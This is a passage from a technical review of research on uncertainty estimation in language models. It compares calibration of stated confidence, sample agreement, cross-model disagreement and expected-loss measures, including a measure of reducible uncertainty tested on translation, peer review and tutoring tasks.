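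Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect and have long observed it in people. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so stated probabilities are too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and the information that the person has reached a certain age. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess $k$, a margin $r$, a minimum age $a$ and a sex $s$, US life tables give the true probability:

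$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a, s)\, q_i(s).$$

Here $S_i(a, s)$ is the chance that someone who has reached age $a$ lives to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance of dying at age $i$. Because the true probability is known, the test avoids the noise from marking single answers right or wrong.

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
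| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Answers rounded to a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |
| Rise in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The reasoning models, which included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were hardly better at guessing than the chat models, but they were much better at stating how likely they were to be right. For Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose by 10 points for every 10 points of difficulty, so its confidence barely responded to difficulty. Across all the models, when a guess had to be within one year to be correct, the average stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%.

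Answer agreement could fail badly on this test. A model that guesses 79 every time has perfect agreement, even if the person is unlikely to die within a year of that age. To avoid this, one would have to ask the model for possible ages at death instead of its best guess. Tuned models may do this poorly, since Jang and colleagues found that they often can't sample from distributions they can describe. Stated confidence therefore has a natural advantage on LifeEval, although Michael and colleagues didn't test repeated sampling.

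They did compare stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher. They caution that the models reasoned before answering, which distorts the probability of the final letter. They also excluded 54 responses in which a model said "maybe" or said it wasn't sure, because they had no rule for scoring them. Excluding these responses may have affected the results slightly.

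### Confidence in one's own answer

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that stated confidence was much worse calibrated than token probabilities. They tested base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, which has four options per question. The table shows ECEs averaged over the six models.

| Confidence | Base | Tuned, in chat format |
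|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated as a percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words, such as "high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer and asked for a confidence in each, so these numbers don't show how overconfident the models are in answers they would choose themselves. Only a quarter of the options are right, so a model that says 95% every time has an ECE of 0.70. The letter probabilities have an advantage because they sum to about 1 over the four options, which makes their average about 25%. P(True) and stated confidence don't have to sum to 1. Their large errors show that tuned models readily give high confidence to wrong answers that appear to be their own.

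Part of this overconfidence comes from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same proposed answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's turn. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for confidence stated as a percentage and 27 for confidence stated in words. The ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. Moving the answer to the user's turn requires no training and reduced the ECE in every combination of model and method.

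This matters for the comparison with expected loss because Wang and Holmes, like Müller and colleagues, asked models about answers that the models had just given. Presenting those answers as the user's might have improved the results for stated confidence and P(True). Measuring answer agreement doesn't require the model to assess its own answer, so it avoids this bias.

The stated confidence of smaller models seems to depend little on their accuracy. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, which covers 11 tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was higher and therefore closer to this fixed level.

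Marked answers can correct the average, but not always by adjusting a temperature. This correction replaces a confidence $c$ with

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If $c$ is above one half, so is $\hat c$, whatever the value of $T$. Adjusting $T$ therefore can't calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set had this problem. Platt scaling, which adds a constant inside $\sigma$, solved it. For Gemma 3 1B on school science questions, it reduced the ECE from 0.69 to 0.03.

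The corrected scores were still of little practical use. That model answered 26% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing, and its AUROC was 0.52. The highest AUROC for any model was 0.66. With Platt scaling, the study could guarantee an error rate of at most 20% among accepted answers for only three of the 22 combinations, and at most 10% for none.

### Training models to state their confidence

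A model can also learn to state better probabilities. Reinforcement learning can reward confidence along with correctness. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, one such reward is

$$z - (c - z)^2.$$

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the chance that the answer is right. Even after training with this reward, Qwen3 8B stated only a few confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues explain that a model learns only from the values it states during training. In their analysis, training pushes the model towards each value in proportion to how often the model already states it.

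Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.2 in the remaining 1%. The push towards 0.2 is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is to fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence values before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and mark them. If a share $q$ of these responses is right, the target for each response is

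$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z.$$

When 60% of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the average target is 0.6. They then select training examples so that every target value appears equally often. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
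|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Rewards for answers and confidence | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then the same rewards | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The improvement in AUROC can't come from rescaling the original confidences with an increasing curve, so training must have changed which answers received high confidence. Training also reduced the error on subjects outside mathematics, though less reliably. On three sets of short factual questions, the ECE was still above 0.30 after the full training. Wang and Holmes found expected loss to be better calibrated than stated confidence on this kind of question.

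The study doesn't show whether trained stated confidence beats answer agreement. Its "self-consistency" measure averages the stated confidences of the responses that give the majority answer, rather than using the size of the majority as the confidence.

The method still relies on repeated sampling, but during training rather than use. Generating the 50 samples per question took about 147 hours on graphics processors, and the fine-tuning took about nine more. Developers do this once, whereas an operator who measures agreement has to generate extra samples for every question.

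### When only a few samples are affordable

Stated confidence can also rank answers better than agreement does when samples are few. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared the two on three reasoning models and 17 tasks. Both improved with more samples, but agreement started with a lower AUROC and was still lower at moderate numbers of samples.

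Agreement performs poorly with only two samples because they either agree or disagree. Every question therefore gets one of two scores, and right and wrong answers often tie. Stated confidence can distinguish answers after a single response, provided the model uses enough different values.

Combining the two measures worked best. With only two samples, a combined score raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either measure alone, even when that measure used many more samples. The gain suggests the measures detect partly different errors. They complemented each other most on mathematics, where developers concentrate reinforcement learning on checkable answers. AUROC measures ranking, so these results don't show whether the combined score is calibrated.

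They also limit what we can conclude from the failure of stated confidence in Müller and colleagues' study. A badly overconfident model can still state lower confidence in its more doubtful answers, though this varies by model. Hobelsberger and colleagues found that a small Llama model's stated confidence ranked answers worse than its sequence likelihood did.

### Unequal terms in the comparison

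Wang and Holmes acknowledge that only expected loss used the utility. GPT-4o-mini's ratings determined both the expected utility and the score it was meant to predict. The other two methods estimated whether an answer was correct, with no information about how strictly the judge would rate it. If the judge gives half credit to incomplete answers, a model can correctly identify its answer as incomplete and still have no basis for predicting 0.5.

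They reply that users often do have a suitable utility, and that being able to use it is an advantage of their method. This is a fair argument for choosing expected loss in practice, but it doesn't show that a model's samples contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. To test that, researchers could describe the scoring rule to the model and ask it to predict its score.

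The methods also used different amounts of computation. Expected loss used ten samples per question, while stated confidence used one answer and a short follow-up. On GPQA, ten responses from a reasoning model come to about 42,000 tokens. Comparing the methods with equal computation would require averaging the stated confidence over ten responses or giving the single response ten times as many tokens for reasoning. The comparison in Wang and Holmes was closer to equal for P(True), because the P(True) prompt included other sampled answers, and P(True) still had a higher ECE on most datasets.

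Estimating expected loss from few samples adds noise, which raises its ECE. Expected loss still had the lowest ECE on four datasets, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

A lower ECE matters most when the user has no marked answers. In that case, expected loss is the safer choice for short factual questions, although its ECE can still be large. With a few hundred marked answers, the user can correct the stated confidence too, and the remaining difference is in how well each measure ranks answers. The evidence on ranking is mixed. Agreement among samples usually does well with ten or more samples, but stated confidence from a reasoning model can match or beat it with fewer.

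Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers that are right or wrong. The main exception is the translation experiment in Wang and Holmes, which used a score for matching strings of characters. Expected loss had an ECE of 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro on translations into Tamil and 0.36 on translations into Kurdish. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, no ECE in their results table is above 0.07, although the text gives averages of 0.08 and 0.10. Either way, calibration differed greatly between models under the same measure.

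Wang and Holmes did not test a competing method in the translation experiment. They consider it harder to ask a model for its uncertainty when the utility involves more than factual correctness. A translation model would have to predict how many character strings its text shares with a reference it has never seen. It might be better at predicting a score from 0 to 10 for how well a reader would understand the text, and that score would also be a more useful target for expected loss.

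## Errors that repeated sampling cannot show, and uncertainty that more information would remove

If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, its samples all agree, so its expected loss is 0. Drawing more samples would not reveal the error. GPT-4.1's confident mistakes on difficult science questions showed that such errors aren't rare.

### Testing whether agreement goes with correctness

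Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turn the assumption behind agreement-based measures into three statements about the responses to a question:

- Sim-Correct: right responses are more similar to the other right responses than wrong responses are.
- Sim-Separate: right responses resemble each other more than wrong responses resemble each other.
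- Sim-Any: right responses resemble the other samples, right or wrong, more than wrong responses do.

Only Sim-Any directly helps someone who doesn't know which responses are right. If the loss is one minus the similarity, Sim-Any means that right responses have a smaller expected loss than wrong ones.

Suppose seven of ten responses say Canberra and three say Sydney, and two responses have a similarity of 1 if they name the same city and 0 otherwise. Each Canberra response matches six of the other nine (0.67) and each Sydney response matches two (0.22), so Sim-Any holds. Sim-Correct also holds, but it could hardly fail for short answers, because correct ones match each other by definition. Sim-Separate fails because the three Sydney responses have a similarity of 1 with each other, just as the seven Canberra responses do.

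Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets for question answering, summarization and writing database queries. They compared average similarities with a one-sided t-test at the 5% level, either within one question or over a group of questions. All three statements held to varying extents across the datasets. When IBM's Granite model answered conversational questions about a passage, with 30 responses per question, correct responses had clearly higher average similarity under each statement. Confidence scores built from these similarities could also outperform the closest competing methods.

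These tests provide little information about repeated errors, however. When every response to a question is wrong, a test within that question is impossible because there is no right response to compare them with. Pooling questions can hide the problem. Suppose all ten responses to one question are right and identical, all ten to a second are wrong and different, and all ten to a third are wrong and identical. The average similarity is 1 for right responses and 0.5 for wrong ones, which supports Sim-Any even though the responses to the third question agree perfectly on a wrong answer.

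The t-tests on pairs of responses also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat the pairs as independent. Thirty responses form 435 pairs, but each response appears in 29 of them. The results, like most of the AUROC and PRR results, support the claim that agreement is a useful sign on average, but a user can't use them to identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

### Asking other models

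A different model may not make the same mistake. A 2025 workshop paper, *Uncovering Confident Failures*, proposed adding a measure of disagreement between models to the usual measure of disagreement within one model. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on ten tasks in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*.

One estimate of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether this is the right model to trust for the question, is between-model disagreement minus within-model disagreement. Within-model disagreement is the average dissimilarity between two responses from the model under test, which is the expected loss of a random response. Between-model disagreement is the average dissimilarity between a response from that model and a response from another model.

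| Model under test | Other models | Within | Between | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always Sydney | always Canberra | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always Sydney | always Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half Canberra, half Sydney | half Canberra, half Sydney | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% Canberra, 40% Sydney | always Canberra | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.08 |

Adding the difference to within-model disagreement gives between-model disagreement, which Hamidieh and colleagues call total uncertainty. This total is also an expected task loss, but with the other models' responses in place of the unknown correct answer. A user who accepts those responses as evidence has a reason to change the answer as well as the uncertainty. For example, if the original model answers Sydney and all the others answer Canberra, returning Canberra is better than returning Sydney with a warning.

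Hamidieh and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They compared two responses from each of the five models with ten responses from one model, so that the number of responses was equal. The total ranked answers by correctness better than within-model disagreement alone, and was also better for deciding which answers to withhold.

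They also divided the answers into thirds by within-model disagreement. In the third with the least disagreement, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. This gap shrank as within-model disagreement rose. It was still significant among the 5% of answers with the least within-model disagreement, where repeated sampling is least able to reveal errors. An earlier method used a second model only when the samples partly disagreed, so it would have skipped these cases.

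The choice of models limits what this method can detect. Hamidieh and colleagues take models from different developers so that the models will make different mistakes. They also want models of similar ability, because they weight each one equally. If four weaker models guess at an obscure fact that the model under test knows, its correct answer will look doubtful. An operator of the strongest available model may therefore have no suitable models to compare it with.

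Models from different developers probably learned from much of the same text, so they may all repeat a misconception that is common in it, as in the second row of the table. On tasks with many acceptable answers, two models can also differ without either being wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found their measure most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions, and on translation.

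### Two prompts with the same Bayes risk

Even when a model's uncertainty is accurate, the Bayes risk doesn't show whether more information would reduce that uncertainty. For example, one prompt might ask how a fair coin will land. Another might ask the model to write out the date "03/04/2025" from a set of company records, when the model can't tell whether the company puts the day or the month first. In both cases the model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, so the Bayes risk under 0–1 loss is 0.5.

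Adding a solved example to the coin prompt, such as an earlier toss that landed heads, doesn't help to predict the next toss of a fair coin. But if a solved example in the date prompt shows that "05/06/2024" in the same records means 5 June, the model can tell that the day comes first, and the Bayes risk for the date falls to 0. Researchers usually call reducible uncertainty, like that about the date, epistemic, and irreducible uncertainty, like that about the coin, aleatoric.

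The distinction matters when getting information takes time or money. A system that asks the user a question whenever its Bayes risk is high would waste the user's time on the coin, because the answer would not lower the risk.

### Measuring the reducible part

Wang and Holmes estimate the reducible part without collecting any new information, by having the model imagine it. They start from a prompt that contains a few solved examples followed by the query $x$. Their procedure is as follows:

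1. Choose some further inputs similar to the query. For the date, these might be other dates from the same records.
2. Have the model answer the first of these inputs, add that answer to the prompt as a solved example, and continue with the next input. Call the resulting set of examples $D$.
3. Put the query after the enlarged set of examples, sample responses, and calculate the expected loss $L_{x,D}(y')$ of each candidate $y'$.
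4. Repeat the procedure with freshly generated examples, so that $D$ varies as much as the model's own uncertainty allows.
5. Compare the best that one fixed response can do with the best that a system can do if it may choose its response after seeing $D$.

The reducible uncertainty is the difference:

$$V(x) = \min_{y'} \mathbb{E}_D\big[L_{x,D}(y')\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\min_{y'} L_{x,D}(y')\Big].$$

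$V$ is an excess risk, the extra loss from answering without the examples. For the date, half of the generated examples put the day first and half put the month first. Any fixed answer is wrong half the time, so the first term is 0.5. An example determines the format, so the second term is 0 and $V$ is 0.5. For the coin, both terms are 0.5 and $V$ is 0.

$V$ can't be negative, because a system that sees the examples could always ignore them and give the fixed response. The measure of Hamidieh and colleagues can be negative, as the last row of the earlier table shows. Wang and Holmes note that the generated examples could also be answers to clarifying questions, which would let a system estimate how much it would gain by asking the user.

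### When a few examples are enough

A Bayesian would define the reducible part as the uncertainty that would disappear if they learned everything there is to learn about the task, such as the coin's exact bias. Wang and Holmes prove that $V$ approaches this quantity as the number of generated examples grows, under three main conditions. The model must predict like a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent draws governed by some unknown $\theta$. The extra inputs must also be independent draws. Finally, it must be possible to learn the distribution of answers to the query from enough examples.

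With a finite number of examples, $V$ is a lower bound on the Bayesian quantity, because the examples may not fully determine $\theta$. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model considers the two equally likely. The Bayes risk for guessing the next flip is 0.5. Someone who knew the bias would be wrong 10% of the time, so the reducible part is 0.4.

| Generated tosses | Expected loss afterwards | Measured reducible part |
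|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| unlimited | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The bound is exact both when no number of examples would help and when a single example would remove all the uncertainty. Choosing inputs closer to the query makes the bound tighter. Wang and Holmes also argue that the full Bayesian quantity isn't always the right target. Someone who can get only three real examples needs to know how much uncertainty those three would remove, and can treat the rest as irreducible.

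A language model may not satisfy the Bayesian condition. Wang and Holmes cite a study of synthetic numerical data by Falck and colleagues (2024), which found that the condition held only for smaller numbers of generated examples. The condition can fail when a model copies its examples. Suppose a model correctly gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads, but raises that to 0.8 after an example that ends in heads, and does the same for tails. Then $V$ is 0.3 when it should be 0, so $V$ is no longer a lower bound.

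The procedure also cannot detect a repeated error. A model that is certain Australia's capital is Sydney will also write Sydney in any example it generates about the capital, so its expected loss is 0 before and after. $V$ is never larger than its first term, so it is 0 whenever the model is certain from the start. Real examples or another model's answers could contradict the mistake, but the imagined information comes from the same model that made it.

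### Deciding which sentences need more examples

Wang and Holmes tested whether $V$ identifies the prompts that benefit most from real information. The task was to translate English sentences into Tamil and Kurdish, 500 for each language. A short prompt contained four example translations chosen at random. A long prompt added the 124 examples whose source sentences were closest to the sentence being translated. The system used the short prompt for most sentences and the long prompt for a limited share.

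The example below shows why ranking sentences by their Bayes risk can be a poor way to choose which to defer. The system has four sentences and can defer two.

| Sentence | Loss, cheap prompt | Loss, expensive prompt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Choosing by total uncertainty defers A and B and lowers the summed loss by 0.30. Choosing by the reducible part defers B and D and lowers it by 0.40, while a random choice lowers it by 0.25 on average. Sentence A might have many good translations, so that no number of examples would show which one the reference uses.

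In the experiment, too, deferring by reducible uncertainty improved translations more than deferring by total uncertainty or at random. The measure also worked well for Kurdish when the system returned a random response instead of the minimum-Bayes-risk one.

$V$ succeeded even though it measured something different from what the system did. To calculate it, Wang and Holmes had a model write paraphrases of the sentence and then translate them, whereas the larger prompt contained human translations of other sentences. They describe $V$ as only a surrogate for the improvement from deferring. It was good enough for ranking, but the experiment doesn't show whether a predicted improvement of 0.1 means an actual improvement of 0.1. The examples in the larger prompt were also more relevant, so the gain can't be attributed to their number alone.

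Computing $V$ requires many generations per sentence, which makes little sense if it only shortens the prompt. It makes more sense when each new piece of information takes a person's time, as with clarifying questions, a use Wang and Holmes suggest.

In an earlier experiment, they checked whether $V$ behaves as reducible uncertainty should. They increased the number of real examples from 4 to 16 for translations into Cantonese, and found that the fall in total uncertainty closely matched the fall in $V$ for individual sentences. The rest of the uncertainty stayed roughly the same, as it should if $V$ is the part that more information removes. They also calculated the average $V$ for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on four languages, using four real examples and eight generated ones.

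| Language | Average reducible uncertainty | Score against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.016 | 0.737 |
| Tamil | 0.059 | 0.392 |
| Cantonese | 0.078 | 0.329 |
| Tigrinya | 0.091 | 0.084 |

Both columns use the score for shared character strings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducible uncertainty is higher for languages that are probably rarer in the training data, as Wang and Holmes expected. But the Tigrinya figure also shows that the measure can reveal little about the gaps in a model's knowledge. GPT-3.5's Tigrinya translations had almost nothing in common with the references, yet the estimated improvement from eight further examples was only 0.09. A person who knows Tigrinya could improve the score far more. The estimate relies on examples that the model writes itself, and its Tigrinya examples would have been about as bad as its translations.

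### Whether there is a true value to estimate

The most common estimate of reducible uncertainty is the entropy of a model's prediction minus the average entropy the prediction would have if the model's parameters were known. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that this difference only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, though researchers often treat it as the exact amount. The estimate may be very inaccurate because it relies on the model's current beliefs about what the data will show.

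The same problem affects expected loss. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to every possible bias of a coin. Its Bayes risk is 0.5, and knowing the bias would reduce this to 0.25 on average, so the estimated reducible part is 0.25. But unlimited tosses would not reduce the risk at all if the coin is fair, and would reduce it to 0 if the coin has two heads. The estimate is an average over all the biases the model allows for, so it may be wrong for a particular coin.

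More data can increase uncertainty. A model that confidently predicts a coin will land heads 90% of the time has a Bayes risk of 0.1. If the coin is fair, enough tosses would raise the risk to 0.5. A measure of the reduction in uncertainty from more data cannot predict this rise if the measure is never negative.

These estimates can still help in choosing data. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the entropy-based estimate is better understood as an approximate measure of how much a model would learn about its parameters from the next observation, which is not ideal when the goal is better predictions. $V$ avoids part of this weakness because it measures only the loss on the query itself, not what the model might learn about anything else. It also uses the way the model actually learns from examples in its prompt, and Bickford Smith and colleagues want measures to reflect actual learning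 instead of an idealised version. The examples are still imaginary, so the criticism from Bickford Smith and colleagues applies to the size of $V$ more than to its use for ranking.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue, more basically, that epistemic uncertainty has no true value, unlike a coin's probability of heads, because it depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge. They studied models that learn to output a probability distribution over possible probabilities, where a wide distribution indicates high epistemic uncertainty. Under losses that researchers had proposed for training such models, a model does best by reporting more certainty than the data justify. After 3 heads in 5 tosses, the loss is smallest if the model is completely certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, and the same is true after 300 heads in 500.

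This result doesn't apply directly to Wang and Holmes, because they infer a model's ignorance from how it predicts several answers in a row instead of training it to report that ignorance. Data can test such predictions. For example, a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and so does a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. But two tosses of the fair coin match half the time, while two tosses of the other coin always match. A model must distinguish the two coins to predict sequences of tosses well. Wang and Holmes cite results by Wen and colleagues (2022) implying that any model that predicts well on average over many tasks would give a similar value of $V$.

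That reply depends on an average over tasks, so it guarantees nothing about a single unusual prompt. It also requires sequences of related examples. Bengs and colleagues point out that ordinary training data usually contain at most one outcome for each input, so learning about an input requires assuming that similar inputs behave alike.

Their point that there is no single true value still holds, but it is less of a problem for $V$ than for most other measures, because $V$ concerns a particular kind and amount of information. We can collect that information, measure how far the actual loss falls, and compare the fall with the prediction over many prompts. The result will rightly differ between eight paraphrases, 124 human translations and a dictionary.

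### Decisions when people disagree

Sometimes more information won't remove the uncertainty, because competent people who have all of it still disagree. Daheim and Gurevych tested the two rules described earlier on two such tasks, peer review and mathematics tutoring. One rule picks the response with the best average utility over the possible scores or teaching strategies, and the other uses only the utility in the worst plausible case.

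They use conformal prediction to decide which cases are plausible. This method uses labeled examples to set a threshold on a classifier's probabilities, so that the set of scores with probabilities above the threshold contains the right score at least 95% of the time, averaged over papers. The guarantee assumes that each paper has one right score. For papers with several reviews, they use a variant that allows for disagreement, with a weaker guarantee of 90%.

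For each paper, three models wrote 64 reviews, and another language model rated how useful each review would be under each possible score. The table shows how actionable the chosen reviews were, as judged by a separate model on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Papers and model | Random review | Best average utility | Best worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, Gemma 3 27B | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.04 |
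| Machine learning, Mistral 3.2 24B | 1.92 | 2.26 | 2.13 |
| Machine learning, Qwen3 30B | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Mixed collection (NLPEER), Gemma 3 27B | 1.89 | 2.15 | 1.93 |
| Mixed collection (NLPEER), Mistral 3.2 24B | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| Mixed collection (NLPEER), Qwen3 30B | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.35 |

Averaging was best in all six rows. Daheim and Gurevych suggest that actionability improved most because the rating prompt listed it first. The risk-averse rule did better on some other criteria. For example, it produced the most verifiable, helpful and well-grounded text when Qwen3 reviewed machine-learning papers.

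The two rules had opposite effects on tutoring. A tutoring model wrote 32 replies to each student, and a reward model trained to judge teaching quality scored the chosen reply.

| Choice of reply | Average reward | Preferred to a random reply | Preferred to the human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.858 | | 71.6% |
| Best average utility | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Best worst-case utility | 0.809 | 39.3% | 62.2% |

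The risk-averse rule was meant to protect students from bad teaching, but it failed because the plausible sets were too wide. On average they contained 77% of the teaching strategies, and more than half the time they included giving a generic reply and telling the student the solution. These two strategies have low utility, so they were usually the worst case, and the rule chose whichever reply best suited these strategies.

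When Daheim and Gurevych increased the number of candidate reviews per paper from 16 to 192 for the Mistral model, the averaging rule chose better reviews but the risk-averse rule chose worse ones. Narrower sets might help, but narrowing them by accepting more errors would weaken the guarantee that makes the risk-averse rule attractive.

It is less clear how much of averaging's success comes from taking uncertainty into account. The classifier predicted the right score for only about a third of the machine-learning papers. Using human reviews to predict the scores raised its accuracy to 59%, but the quality of the chosen reviews didn't change significantly. The chosen reviews were also compared with a random review, so part of the improvement may come from a language model picking a good draft out of 64, whatever score the paper deserves.
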